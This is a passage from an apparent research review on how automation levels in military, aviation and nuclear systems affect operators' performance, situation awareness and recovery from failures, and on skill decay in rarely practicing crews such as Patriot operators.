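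In the later Air Force experiments, participants assigned new jobs to aircraft and then rerouted them. They finished both tasks faster when the two had similar levels of automation than when one was highly automated and the other was not. A follow-up with a heavier workload produced further evidence of mode errors, in which people act on a false belief about what the computer is doing. Ruff and Calhoun warn that finely adjusting the automation of each task could cancel out the benefits.

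This is a problem for systems such as Patriot and Aegis, which let crews automate some decisions and keep others. This flexibility keeps crews involved where their judgment matters most, but they have to remember which decisions they still have to make.

### A student at a simulated console

These experiments agree most closely that people often accept the computer's mistakes. In the submarine task, people noticed fewer mistakes when the computer acted without asking. The effect on situation awareness varies much more. Awareness fell when automation processed information about submarine contacts, did not fall when it carried out the actions, and may have risen when it fired for the operators of unmanned aircraft. Evidence that people cannot resume the work once they know they must is more limited than the theory would suggest.

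Most participants were students or other novices who, like those in the earlier laboratory experiments, had little skill to lose. Comparing them with equally inexperienced people working manually can therefore miss a return-to-manual deficit that a trained crew might show.

Experience could help a crew notice a wrong label, since an officer who knows how damaged aircraft fly home may have reason to doubt a label that a student would accept. But experienced crews have also seen thousands of correct labels, which could make them less likely to question a wrong one. Participants in an experiment lasting an hour or two can learn to rely on a computer, but they can't acquire the habits of a unit that has used it for years, or the belief, passed on by instructors, that the computer's judgment is better than their own.

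In the earlier comparison of students with expert submariners, uncertain contact locations lowered only the students' situation awareness. Experts may not resist the effects of automation equally well, because they have trained for uncertain sonar contacts throughout their careers but may rarely have practiced with a computer that presents wrong answers as certain.

In simulations, firing also has no lethal consequences. A participant who loses six cents for shooting down a friendly aircraft may accept the computer's advice more readily than an officer who would have to live with the deaths. But an officer who fears letting a missile through may be just as reluctant to overrule the computer. Chinnis and colleagues penalized both errors equally, so their results cannot show which fear would affect officers more.

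## Pooled results and whether they hold for professional operators

Most experiments on automation are too small to be conclusive on their own. Endsley and Kiris found that automation lowered people's comprehension of the situation, while Endsley and Kaber, with only a few students at each level of automation, found that it raised comprehension. In 2014 Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens, Huiyang Li and Dietrich Manzey pooled 18 experiments, including these two.

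The claim being tested is that more automation improves normal performance and worsens performance when the automation fails. This is called the routine-failure trade-off. It is also called the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. If it holds for trained crews, each increase in a weapon system's automation creates a weakness that stays hidden until something goes wrong. Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning, who study operators in nuclear power plant simulators, object that the evidence comes mainly from simple tasks and that nobody has shown the trade-off in complex professional work.

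### How the researchers pooled the experiments

A meta-analysis usually averages the size of the effect across studies. Few of the original papers reported effect sizes, so Onnasch's team used rankings instead. They ranked the conditions in each experiment from least to most automated, starting with manual work. They then ranked the same conditions by results, such as how well people performed after a failure, and treated two conditions as tied unless the difference between them was statistically significant.

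Kendall's tau measures how well two such rankings agree, by comparing the conditions two at a time. A pair agrees if the more automated condition has the better result and disagrees if it has the worse one. When some results are tied, the formula is:

tau = (agreeing pairs − disagreeing pairs) ÷ √(all pairs × pairs without a tie)

An experiment that compares manual work, low automation and high automation has three pairs of conditions. If high automation gives significantly better results than the other two, which are tied, tau is 2 ÷ √(3 × 2) ≈ 0.82. If results get significantly worse with each increase in automation, tau is −3 ÷ √(3 × 3) = −1.

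Tau measures how consistent a trend is but not how large. An experiment in which automation delays recovery by half a second can score the same as one with a delay of half a minute. A small experiment with no significant differences scores zero, even if people recovered much more slowly on average. The researchers then averaged the scores, giving each experiment equal weight regardless of its number of participants.

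| Measure | Experiments | Average tau | One-sided p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine performance | 16 | +0.51 | < 0.001 |
| Return-to-manual performance | 9 | −0.34 | 0.03 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 | 0.05 |
| Reported workload | 12 | −0.24 | 0.06 |

All four averages are in the predicted direction. More automation went with better routine performance and lower workload, but also with worse awareness and worse performance after a failure. The evidence is much stronger for the benefit than for the costs. The tests were one-sided, meaning they could detect an effect only in the predicted direction. Two-sided tests would double the p-values to about 0.06 for performance after a failure and 0.10 for awareness, both above the usual threshold of 0.05.

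Three of the nine experiments account for most of the return-to-manual result. The effect was −0.84 in Endsley and Kiris's navigation task, and −0.82 and −1 in two experiments by Manzey's group in Berlin. The other six average about −0.06. This shows that few experiments support the effect, but not that the effect is absent, since leaving out the most extreme results always shrinks an average.

An average tau can also miss a performance loss that doesn't rise steadily with automation. In Endsley and Kaber's box-clearing experiment, students recovered poorly at automation levels 3 and 8, but the tau for return-to-manual performance was +0.03, about what it would be if automation made no difference.

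Another weakness of the awareness figure is that it combines direct tests such as SAGAT with mistakes that Onnasch's team counted as evidence of lost awareness, including following wrong advice from the computer. This is close to the circular reasoning that Flach and Billings criticized.

The team counted performance as return-to-manual only when the automation had broken down completely and people had to take over the whole task, as an air-defense crew would if its computer stopped working. If the computer instead labeled a friendly aircraft hostile and the crew failed to catch the error, that failure would count as a loss of awareness in the meta-analysis.

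### The boundary between analysis and action

Onnasch's team also looked for a point at which automation becomes especially risky. For the six experiments in which added automation went from analyzing information to selecting actions, they reported an average tau of +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for return-to-manual performance. Citing the generation effect, they suggested that people who choose actions themselves keep the understanding they need to take over.

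The tau of −0.90 is weaker evidence than its size suggests, because it appears that only the two Berlin experiments, of the six in the team's own table, have any return-to-manual results. Their average is (−0.816 − 1) ÷ 2 = −0.908, which matches the published figure apart from rounding. Manzey, Onnasch and their colleague Reichenbach ran both experiments. The routine figure of +0.68 is harder to reproduce, because the six published values average +0.74.

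The boundary is plausible, and one research group has found support for it twice. Experiments by Crocoll and Coury and by Rovira and colleagues give it some separate support, although neither tested how people took over after a breakdown. The submarine experiments fit it less well, because awareness fell even when automation only handled information.

The boundary also would not separate Patriot's two modes. In semi-automatic mode, the software already helps select the action by ranking targets in the order it proposes to engage them. Automatic mode automates more of that stage.

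### The few professionals in the pooled studies

Onnasch's team reported that participants' expertise made no difference to the trade-off, but students took part in 14 of the 18 experiments. *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2018) examined the remaining four and found little sign of the trade-off. In two of these, including one on rerouting unmanned aircraft, military personnel did tasks outside or only partly within their expertise. The other two tested airline pilots and air traffic controllers.

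The pilots performed better with more automation in normal conditions, but their experiment contributed no return-to-manual score. The claim that the trade-off applies to experts when automation fails therefore depends only on the controllers, whose score in the meta-analysis was zero. With so little data, the researchers could not have detected a difference between experts and students.

Metzger and Parasuraman (2005), in *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management*, gave experienced controllers an aid that warned of conflicts, in which two aircraft are on course to come too close. The aid improved the controllers' performance and reduced their workload when it was reliable, but when it was inaccurate, they detected one particular conflict better without it.

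This is the pattern expected from the trade-off, but the evidence for a disadvantage with the inaccurate aid is weak. Endsley gives it a p-value of 0.14 and notes that the 20 controllers always worked with the less reliable aid last. The meta-analysis scored the study as zero on every measure, which is understandable for the failure result but hard to reconcile with the reported benefit of the reliable aid.

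Another experiment with controllers, not among the 18, gives clearer evidence about awareness. In a study for the U.S. Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), *Decision Support Automation Research in the En Route Air Traffic Control Environment*, Willems and Heiney (2002) had 16 certified controllers manage simulated traffic on operational equipment. The controllers used paper records of each flight, electronic records that indicated conflicts, or a tool that predicted conflicts and let them try out solutions. They worked with light and heavy traffic, both as the radar controller and as the data controller who assists.

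More automation generally lowered the controllers' situation awareness and raised their workload, though on some measures awareness was lowest with the intermediate level of automation. When expert observers saw a difference in performance, they rated the controllers higher with more automation.

Eye tracking suggests one reason the controllers lost awareness. With more automation, data controllers looked less at the radar display and more at the new tool. These professionals still made the decisions, but the tool drew their attention away from the traffic. An air-defense operator might likewise watch the engagement queue and neglect the underlying tracks. The experiment doesn't show whether the controllers would have recovered more slowly if the tool had failed.

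### The nuclear simulator experiment

Jamieson and Skraaning published a more direct test in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2019). They used data from the Halden Reactor Project, an international research program based in Norway that tests nuclear operators in a full-scope simulator, which reproduces the workings of an entire plant. Each of the eight crews had three licensed operators and worked under four conditions, one manual and three with increasing help from a computer system for carrying out written procedures.

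Each scenario had three phases. In the first, which took about 30 minutes, the crew tested the plant's pressure relief system by opening and closing 16 small pilot valves. One of these failed and left a larger relief valve stuck open. The procedure system could not go on to its next step, and the operators were expected to close a separate block valve. In the second phase, a new disturbance, such as a steam leak, brought the relief system into use. In the third, the reactor shut down automatically, which exposed the stuck valve again. The researchers used four versions with different valves and disturbances.

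The operators' response times, task performance and workload did not differ significantly between the four conditions. Their situation awareness scores rose with automation, the opposite of the predicted effect. The trend was significant (p = 0.01) and accounted for about 30% of the variation in the scores.

*Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2018), a set of slides that appears to describe the same experiment, reports that operators rated their cooperation with the automation as worse when it did more. They also reported more of the difficulties associated with being out of the loop. The effect on cooperation (effect size 0.41) was larger than the effect on awareness (0.30).

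The same slides describe an earlier experiment, in a French simulator, that also found no measurable drop in performance when something failed. Automated procedures made routine work more efficient but had no measurable effect on awareness or workload. However, most participants were engineers rather than licensed operators. They worked alone and did not have to use the procedure system. The reported statistics suggest that only about six people took part, so the experiment could have missed a large drop in performance.

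A 2009 study at Halden tested much more extensive automation. The system took a plant from a cold start to half power, and operators helped when something failed. Researchers searched performance records, videos and interviews for moments when a crew had lost track. They identified 17 probable cases for experts to examine, and concluded that performance had not declined as expected. The study had other purposes and was not a controlled comparison of degrees of automation, so it provides little evidence about what less automation would have done.

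### What counts as an automation failure

In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (2020), Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues raised five objections to the nuclear experiment. One was that a valve had failed, rather than the procedure system whose degree of automation (DOA) the researchers varied. In their view, a proper test would have the procedure system disappear, recommend a wrong step or fail to report a critical fault. A procedure system that keeps working might help the crew deal with a broken valve.

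Endsley sided with Wickens and colleagues in a 2024 commentary, except that she considered the valve failure representative of many real automation failures. In the presentation for NASA, Wickens himself counts the Boeing 737 MAX crashes as automation failures, because the software behaved in ways the pilots did not expect. In those crashes, the software acted on false sensor readings.

Jamieson and Skraaning distinguish failures of the automation itself, such as a loss of power, from what they call systemic failures. In a systemic failure, the automation may work as designed but receive false information or encounter conditions it was not designed for. The "unknown" label on the friendly fighter with a broken transponder would be an example.

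The critics are therefore right that the nuclear scenario was realistic, but it tested only part of the claim, as Wickens and colleagues argue. When the valve stuck, the procedure system could not continue, which showed the crew that something was wrong. An air-defense computer with a wrong label can continue to a launch without any such sign. The experiment shows little about whether professionals notice when automation makes an error and keeps running.

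### The measure of situation awareness

The critics measured awareness with the Important Parameter Assessment Questionnaire (IPAQ). After each scenario, operators rated how important each of eight plant measurements had been, on a scale from 1 to 6. The critics scored each rating only as agreeing or disagreeing with experts' ratings.

Wickens and colleagues object that an operator can know that a valve matters without knowing whether it is open. A test such as SAGAT would measure knowledge of the valve's current state. They also suspect that IPAQ partly measures general knowledge of the plant. Endsley adds that researchers had not validated IPAQ, and that operators who answered at the end may already have worked out what had happened, so they could get a perfect score despite having been confused earlier.

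General knowledge of the plant is unlikely to explain the result, because the same crews worked under all four conditions. But the automated procedures might have shown operators which measurements mattered. If so, their ratings would have improved without their knowing any more about the plant's current state.

Jamieson and Skraaning reply that no measure of situation awareness is fully validated for this kind of work. IPAQ developed from an earlier measure based on where operators looked. In two studies, scores on that earlier measure were related to scores on a freeze-based test, which supports the earlier measure more than it supports IPAQ. Jamieson and Skraaning also accuse Wickens and colleagues of a double standard, since the meta-analysis accepted operators' mistakes as indirect evidence about awareness.

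One of Endsley's statistical objections to the awareness result, that the ranges of uncertainty around the four averages overlapped, is mistaken. When the same people take part in every condition, those ranges include stable differences between people, which the comparison between conditions removes. The ranges can therefore overlap even when nearly everyone changes in the same direction.

The result is therefore probably not due to chance, but it is weak evidence that automation improved the kind of awareness operators need to take over quickly. It shows that operators' judgments of what had been important came closer to experts'.

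### Eight crews and a missing comparison

Wickens and colleagues also argued that eight crews might be too few to reveal a real effect of automation on performance, so the non-significant result does not rule one out. Endsley pointed out that the Halden team had only eight measurements of performance in each condition.

Jamieson and Skraaning accepted that their original test may have been weak and added data from two more scenarios. The effects on response time and task performance were still far from significant (p = 0.78 and p = 0.70). They estimated that the new analysis had a 94% chance of detecting an effect of the size they assumed (its statistical power), but it could still have missed a smaller effect. Shayne Loft, who leads the submarine research, recommended Bayesian statistics, which can measure how strongly data support the absence of an effect.

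Even with the extra data, the experiment provides almost no information on how automation affects the response to a first failure. Each crew met a stuck valve in all four scenarios, and Endsley argued that after the first one they would expect another. Jamieson and Skraaning replied that they had randomized the order of the conditions, and that crews continued to differ in whether and when they found the solution. Randomization prevents expectation from favoring one condition, but it cannot make a fourth failure as surprising as the first. With eight crews and four conditions, only about two crews could have met their first stuck valve in each condition.

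It also didn't measure routine performance, which Wickens and colleagues consider essential for testing a trade-off. Without that measure, a study can't show whether automation improved routine performance while worsening performance after a failure. Still, if automation had no effect on performance after a failure, that would contradict half of the trade-off claim, whatever happened in routine work. Jamieson and Skraaning's 2018 article listed the routine effect as zero, which could be mistaken for a finding of no effect when the effect wasn't measured.

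### How much weight to give the operators' ratings

Wickens and colleagues thought the critics had dismissed the operators' ratings too readily. The ratings came from direct questions about out-of-the-loop problems, and they followed the predicted trend. Loft agreed that the ratings deserved weight, because experienced operators learn to judge what they can handle. An operator might realize that the automation would be hard to manage in a busier situation, even though the crew had coped with this one.

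Jamieson and Skraaning replied that operators may have disliked the automation because it was new to them, or may have said what they thought the researchers expected. Both explanations are possible, but the ratings are hard to ignore because they came from experienced professionals, whose participation is the study's main advantage over research with students.

The ratings and the performance results can also both be right. Crews may have found the highly automated system harder to work with and made up for it with extra effort, although the workload scores show no sign of this. A difficulty that crews can overcome with more time could still matter in a system that fires in seconds.

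### Exceptions to a general claim

Endsley also suggested that the nuclear crews might not have shown the trade-off because they were following a checklist, had no competing tasks and may have had unusually clear displays. Jamieson and Skraaning replied that the crews did have competing tasks, since they had to monitor the plant and deal with several developing problems at once. They also argued that if the trade-off depends on such conditions, its supporters should say so in advance instead of presenting it as a general rule.

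Endsley answers that automation makes trouble more likely, not certain, so an experiment in which crews cope does not refute the claim. This is a reasonable reading, but it makes the claim harder to test. If supporters can explain every contrary result by a good display or a suitable task, the trade-off is open to Dekker and Hollnagel's complaint about complacency, that no result could prove it wrong. To avoid this, researchers would have to predict, before running an experiment, which displays and tasks protect operators.

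Another nuclear experiment had results closer to what Wickens and Endsley would expect. Tao compared paper, electronic and computer-based emergency procedures and found that high automation improved performance and reduced mental workload but lowered situation awareness. Results for awareness therefore differ even within one industry and one kind of task. How the studies measured awareness may explain part of the difference.

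### What aviation accidents add

Endsley used accidents to show that the problem also affects experienced operators in real work. *Automation in Aviation* (Gawron, 2019) lists 26 accidents and incidents from 1972 to 2013. In the earliest, an Eastern Air Lines crew near Miami was preoccupied with an apparent landing-gear fault. A light force on the controls disengaged the automatic altitude hold, the pilots did not hear the altitude alert, and the aircraft crashed. The list also includes the Boeing 747 whose autopilot masked the effects of a failing engine.

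Endsley classified 58% of the 26 events as involving reduced awareness from being out of the loop, 27% as involving confusion about what the automation was doing, and 36% as involving difficulty directing it. Some events fell into more than one category.

These cases are good evidence that professional crews can lose track of automated systems, with fatal results, but they cannot show that the risk rises with the degree of automation. Most of the list comes from an FAA team that was looking for human-factors problems in the cockpit, so a high proportion of such problems is to be expected. The list also omits flights on which automation prevented an accident or a crew recovered without trouble. To compare degrees of automation, researchers would need accident rates for similar flights at each degree.

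In several of the events, a pilot entered the wrong value, such as a descent rate of 3,300 feet per minute instead of an angle of 3.3 degrees. A confusing control panel can cause this kind of error even when the pilot is fully involved in flying. In a separate set of reports that Gawron describes, 28% involved incorrect settings and only 6% involved pilots being unaware of the automation's mode. The FAA team suspected that the second figure was too low, because people cannot easily report what they did not notice.

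Jamieson and Skraaning also study aviation accidents, but use them to find realistic failures to reproduce in simulators. They can learn from an accident how a faulty sensor misled both a computer and a crew, but they still need an experiment to find out whether a crew with less automation would have coped better.

### Ranking automation in real systems

The critics' more basic objection is that real systems are hard to rank by level of automation, a problem that a larger sample would not solve. In a laboratory, researchers can build three versions of a task and rank them easily, but a nuclear plant has hundreds of controllers, safety limits and automatic sequences that switch on and off independently. When Jamieson and Skraaning tried to rank six realistic scenarios from a 1998 experiment by level of automation, they could produce almost any order by changing which devices they counted and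 how.

Airlines have had similar trouble. An FAA working group reported that several wrote policies around a simple ladder of automation levels, then dropped them after gaining experience. Pilots use the autopilot, automatic throttle and other features in different combinations, and no single ladder covers every combination.

Patriot has the same problem on a smaller scale, because its identification setting is separate from its engagement mode. One crew might label every track by hand and let the computer fire, while another lets the computer label the tracks and fires by hand. Neither arrangement is clearly more automated overall, so the ranking used in the meta-analysis cannot compare them. None of the 18 experiments in the meta-analysis required such a comparison.

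The objection limits where the trade-off can be used to make predictions, but the idea is still useful. When a Patriot crew switches from semi-automatic to automatic mode and changes nothing else, the degree of automation clearly rises. Researchers could test the effect of that change without ranking every combination of settings.

### What remains undecided

In *The Harder They Fall?* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning answered the five objections and kept their skeptical conclusion. Wickens and colleagues had called the use of the trade-off in complex professional settings "an open issue for further research", which describes the evidence more fairly than that conclusion does. The pooled experiments make it plausible that more automation leaves operators, mainly novices, worse at handling its failures. The nuclear experiment casts doubt on a large effect of this kind when licensed crews face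 a visible fault they have met before. Neither shows how a professional crew would respond if, after months of reliable operation, the computer were wrong and there were no sign of the error.

Experience could help or hurt in that situation. Loft has observed that in aviation and defense, automation tends to fail under particular conditions, and operators learn when to expect trouble. In most experiments the failures come at random, so participants can't learn this, which may make automation look more dangerous than it is for experts. But the failures are also frequent, which keeps participants on their guard, as in the early tracking experiments, and makes automation look less dangerous than it is for experts.

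By 2024 the two sides had found some common ground on method. Fifteen commentaries accompanied an article by Skraaning and Jamieson on the meaning of automation failure, and none defended the usual practice of making automation stop or err without explanation. Skraaning and Jamieson are now studying systemic failures in the nuclear simulator, starting with whether these cause problems for crews at all.

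To test rare failures by observing ten first failures at each of four degrees of automation, researchers would need 40 professional crews, five times as many as took part at Halden.

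## Skill decay in crews who rarely engage manually

A crew that notices the computer's mistake still needs the skill to correct it. Bainbridge predicted that people who mostly monitor would lose such skills through lack of use. An afternoon's experiment is too short to test this, but studies of skill retention use longer gaps without practice, and their results give some idea of what a crew might forget.

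### Train, wait, retest

In a retention study, researchers train people, test them, and test them again after a period without practice. To compare different tasks, they divide the change in the average score by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely people's scores vary. Suppose newly trained operators correctly identify an average of 80 out of 100 tracks, with a standard deviation of 10, and 70 after six months without practice. Their average has fallen by one standard deviation. The average operator now does about as well as the 16th-lowest scorer among 100 newly trained operators.

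Without the test at the end of training, nobody can tell whether an operator who later identifies 70 tracks correctly has forgotten a good deal or was never any better.

The retest also gives people practice, which can hide the loss. Researchers found in the early 20th century that people regain an old physical skill in far fewer attempts than they needed to learn it. Tatel (2023), in *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay*, notes that the saying about never forgetting how to ride a bicycle describes this quick relearning. If researchers average ten attempts at the retest, the result overstates how well people did on the first, which may be the only attempt a Patriot crew gets when it has 15 seconds to veto a launch.

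### How much people forget

In 1998 Winfred Arthur and colleagues pooled 178 results on many kinds of skill. According to the figures Tatel reproduces, performance fell by 0.95 standard deviations on average. The drop was almost zero within a day, 1.01 after one to seven days, 0.65 after one to three months and 1.27 after more than a year, though the last figure comes from only three results.

People are unlikely to remember more after two months than after a week. The studies with short gaps probably used tasks that are easier to forget, and in some, people memorized nonsense syllables. When Tatel repeated the analysis with studies from the same period, limited to skills with a physical component, the loss in accuracy over a week or less was 0.13.

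The newest large analysis, *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), covers only procedural skills and draws on 1,344 results from 457 reports. The table shows its estimates of when people lose half of what they gained in training, along with predictions from Tatel's thesis. Losses are in standard deviations.

| What researchers measured | Added loss per month | Predicted loss at 6 months | Predicted loss at 12 months | Half of training gain lost after |
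|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.08 | 0.72 | 1.18 | 6.5 months |
| Speed | 0.06 | 0.52 | 0.90 | 13 months |
| Accuracy and speed combined | 0.06 | 0.96 | 1.33 | 11 months |

For accuracy, the thesis fits a straight line to the results:

predicted loss = 0.25 + 0.08 × months without practice

Training had improved accuracy by an average of 1.49 standard deviations, so half the gain is about 0.75. The predicted loss reaches 0.75 after (0.75 − 0.25) ÷ 0.08 ≈ 6 months, or 6.5 with the unrounded numbers. If the loss continued at the same rate, the whole gain would disappear after about 15 months.

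The 6.5-month figure is too uncertain for a commander to use as a retraining deadline. Nearly half of the gaps in Tatel's main analysis were shorter than a week, and only 14 of 493 were longer than a year, so the later part of the line rests on little data. Gap length explained only about 14% of the variation in accuracy results. In 378 of the 1,352 results in the thesis, people did better after the gap than before it, often because the gap was so short that they were still learning.

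Another meta-analysis, *Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training*, pooled 111 results from workplace-relevant training. The average loss was smaller, at 0.38, and did not rise steadily with the length of the gap.

Tatel's estimates also leave out much of what an air-defense operator does. To be included, a study had to test a physical action, so reciting a procedure or answering written questions did not count. Deciding whether to engage is harder for an operator than pressing the switch, which takes little physical skill.

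### What makes a skill last

How quickly skills decay depends on the kind of task. Arthur and colleagues found in 1998 that people lost more skill on cognitive tasks than on physical ones. Tatel found that accuracy declined 0.11 standard deviations per month more slowly on real-world tasks than on laboratory tasks. Military and transportation tasks followed the same pattern, so the average for all tasks may exaggerate how quickly soldiers forget.

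Skill at more complex tasks also tended to last better, which seems to conflict with the 1998 finding. But Tatel's measure of complexity included the number of actions and cues in a task, so a largely physical task could still count as complex. The real-world tasks were also more complex than the laboratory ones, which makes the effect of complexity hard to separate from that of the setting.

Thorough initial learning should help too. MITRE's (2021) review of skill-retention research describes three experiments from 1978 in which students memorized lists of words. Seeing the words several times helped more when the test came after 48 hours than after 20 minutes. Tatel compared the number of practice attempts across studies and found no clear sign of a similar benefit. This is weak evidence against the idea, because ten attempts at a simple movement and ten at a surgical procedure are very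 different amounts of learning.

People who once met a standard in emergency skills can perform very badly after seldom practicing them. In one study that Tatel cites, only 5% of medical students passed a test of first aid and basic life support two years after certification. The pass rate doesn't show how much each student's skills had declined, since a student who narrowly failed counts the same as one who had forgotten everything.

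Military studies also report skill decay. Henik and colleagues reported in 1999 that people forget the procedures for tasks such as operating a tank's gunner position or missile launcher, and that simple refresher exercises often fail to restore this knowledge. Wisher and colleagues noted in 1991 that most reservists get few chances to practice after their initial training, so the Army has long had to ask how much refresher training they need before it sends them on active duty.

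Unlike a reservist, who may stop doing the job altogether, an operator in automatic mode watches a computer do it every day. The best evidence on whether watching preserves a skill comes from airline pilots.

### Pilots who could fly but lost their place

In a 1971 study of instrument flying, Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained pilots to proficiency, stopped them from flying for four months and tested them again. The pilots could still read the instruments and handle the controls well if they had learned these skills thoroughly, but they were significantly worse at remembering procedures, keeping track of which steps they had completed, calculating in their heads and recognizing abnormal situations.

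In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) asked whether the same split appears in pilots who fly constantly but rely mostly on automation. They tested 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots in a full simulator. The pilots had flown an average of 17,844 hours, including 623 in the previous year.

To test hand-flying, Casner and colleagues turned off the autopilot and the display that tells pilots how to move the controls. Only two of the 16 pilots said they practiced this way at least sometimes. During the arrival, the pilots followed 47 of 48 course assignments. They missed 7 of 48 speed assignments and 5 of 48 altitude assignments, compared with 4 and 1 when the autopilot was on. These differences were not statistically significant. The researchers describe the pilots' hand-flying as rusty but largely intact.

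The pilots did worse when they had to navigate with radio beacons instead of the flight computer. All of them had practiced this extensively early in their careers, and none had kept it up. Fifteen tuned the radio correctly and fifteen reached the beacon, so they had not forgotten how to use the equipment. After that, many lost track of where they were and what came next:

- Four did not set the course for the final approach.
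- Seven misplaced the point where they had to abandon the landing, by two nautical miles or more.
- Three descended below the minimum safe altitude.
- Six flew the wrong heading after abandoning the landing.

Only one pilot completed the arrival, approach and abandoned landing without a significant navigation error.

In the last part of the test, the researchers secretly disabled the system that warns of instrument faults. They made the pilot's altimeter lag, skewed the heading indicator and finally made every airspeed reading in the cockpit false. The pilots almost always said that something was wrong, but many did not find out what. Twelve of the 16 followed the faulty altimeter away from their assigned altitude, including all five who did not check the other altimeters. With the false airspeed, 15 pilots came close enough to a stall to set off the warning, and half set it off at least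 four times.

Casner and colleagues tested each pilot only once, so they could not measure how much skill any of them had lost. The pilots reported extensive early training, so they had probably once navigated better. The results on faulty instruments are harder to interpret, because false airspeed readings might confuse even a pilot in constant practice. A comparison group of pilots who flew without automation would have helped but would be hard to find among 747 crews.

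### Does watching count as practice?

Airlines expect pilots to follow along as the flight computer works, for instance by checking its calculations. If pilots did this faithfully, they would practice navigation on every flight. To find out where pilots' attention was, researchers asked them roughly every two minutes whether they were thinking about the flight.

Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (correlation 0.56) and set off more stall warnings when the airspeed readings were false (correlation 0.76). Casner and colleagues take this as a sign that pilots who habitually stop following the automation lose the skills it replaces.

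A simpler explanation for the correlations is that pilots made mistakes because they were daydreaming during the test. The researchers could not rule this out because they did not ask what the pilots were thinking about during the instrument failures. They would have needed to follow the same pilots for several years to distinguish lasting decay from a lapse of attention on the day. The study gives a reason to hope that active monitoring preserves skill, but does not establish that it does. The researchers also question whether people can learn to monitor an automated system much better than they do now.

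### Which skills a fire-control operator needs

A Patriot operator does almost nothing equivalent to hand-flying, because the physical work is selecting tracks and pressing switches. The rest of the job is following what each aircraft is doing, remembering which rules and corridors are in force, and recognizing when a label doesn't fit the aircraft. These tasks are more like navigating and diagnosing faults, which the pilots did poorly, than holding an altitude by hand, which they did well.

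If the comparison holds, a crew that has not fought a manual engagement for a year may press the right switches in the right order but still struggle with the engagement decision, much as the pilots tuned the right beacon and then lost track of where they were. An inspector who checked only the console procedures would miss this problem.

The pilots could also check a lagging altimeter against a working one nearby, though five did not look. An air-defense operator may have no second instrument to check a radar track's label against, in which case the operator has to notice that the aircraft's behavior doesn't match the label.

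### Skills that Patriot crews never acquired

Most of the Army's evidence concerns crews that never became proficient rather than crews that lost their skills. According to Hawley, after the 1991 Gulf War the Army used less experienced Patriot crews and trained them less while relying more on the automatic mode. It did so in the common but mistaken belief that a more automated system needs less expertise.

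*Developing Effective Adaptive Missile Crews and Command and Control Teams* (Hawley and Mares, 2007) describes the training program of one Patriot battalion. New soldiers had to master basic skills within 90 days of arriving. They had 180 days to qualify for an operational crew, which meant handling a medium-intensity air battle, and 270 days to complete the advanced level. Some interviewees called the 180-day qualification a "learners permit".

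Other organizations took far longer to train operators. An Israeli officer needed at least 31 months of training and unit experience to become a fully certified tactical control officer on Patriot. U.S. air traffic controllers who handle aircraft between airports needed 28 to 40 months. The comparisons are inexact because the American battalion's deadlines ran from a soldier's arrival, excluding earlier schooling, while the controllers' total included academy training. Hawley and Mares do not show that Israeli crews made better decisions.

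Hawley and Mares argue that 270 days is too short, citing the psychologist Donald Norman's estimate that a complex skill takes at least 5,000 hours of practice, or two years of full-time work. At that rate, about 48 hours a week, a soldier with no other duties could practice for about 1,850 hours in 270 days. Norman's figure is a rule of thumb that was not derived from air-defense crews, but the shortfall is large enough that a somewhat lower estimate would not remove it.

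An Army board that investigated Patriot's mistaken attacks in 2003 criticized the training's emphasis on "rote drills", in which crews repeat a fixed sequence of actions. Drills suit tasks that follow the same steps each time, such as setting up the equipment. Hawley and Mares argue that drills prepare crews poorly for air battles, because quick decisions depend on recognizing patterns, and crews that have seen only textbook attacks know few of them.

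Hawley and Mares distinguish routine expertise, the ability to handle ordinary situations, from adaptive expertise, the ability to notice that a situation is not ordinary and work out what to do. Automation makes this distinction more important because it leaves the crew mainly with unusual cases, where drills help least. Hawley says that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is in effect fully automated.

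Rotation makes it harder for crews to gain experience. Hawley writes that routine Army personnel practices move operators out of hands-on jobs before they become truly proficient. Soldiers who leave the console this early have little expertise to lose, so frequent rotation may reduce skill decay in individuals but keep the unit inexperienced, because it has to start again with each replacement.

### Telling the two problems apart

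Staff in Patriot units told researchers that soldiers arrived from the Army's school with a basic certificate but did not meet its standard. The soldiers may have forgotten what they learned before they reached the unit, or the school may have certified them too easily. Hawley and Mares recommend reviewing the basics, particularly if more than a month has passed. The battalion's own program describes air-battle skills as "highly perishable", based on an instructor's judgment rather than a measurement.

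A test of new Patriot software in 2005 and 2006 provides clearer evidence. The unit completed its training events on schedule, but individuals and crews did not reach the required standard. They had only just finished the training, so a long period without practice cannot explain why they fell short.

*An Alternative Front End Analysis Strategy for Complex Systems* (Cobb, Brent and colleagues, 2014) lists skill decay as one of three factors in Patriot crews' mistaken engagement decisions, along with a lack of expertise and poor communication within the crew. It also says that peacetime training often does not reach the intensity at which crews would make such decisions in war. This makes decay plausible, but listing it as a factor does not show how many errors it caused. Neither Hawley nor Hawley and Mares compare crews' scores at certification with the same crews' scores after months of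 monitoring. The case that Patriot crews lose skills this way rests mainly on evidence from pilots, medical staff and other soldiers.

Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2006) argue in *Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems* that automation need not impair operators' skills, but can do so when an organization introduces it badly and trains people inadequately. A crew with short training and little manual work would then learn less and have few chances to reinforce what it learned.

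The Army could use an ordinary retention study to tell whether crews had forgotten a skill or never learned it. Researchers would test crews at certification with unfamiliar scenarios, then retest a different group of them at three, six and twelve months with new scenarios of equal difficulty, so that one retest wouldn't serve as practice for the next. They could also count the sessions each crew needed to return to its original score. A crew that had forgotten the skill should recover quickly, while one that had never learned it would take about as long as a beginner.

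A crew that has forgotten how to engage manually needs regular practice, but one that never learned needs longer initial training and more time in the job. A short refresher course would help the second crew little, because it would have few skills to refresh.

### Simulators and scheduled practice

For crews that were once proficient, even occasional practice seems to help. Tatel found that accuracy fell by 0.06 standard deviations less per month in studies where people had some chance to perform the task during the gap. That is large relative to the average decline of 0.08 per month, but there was no similar difference for speed. Because the comparison is between studies, other differences among them may explain part of the result.

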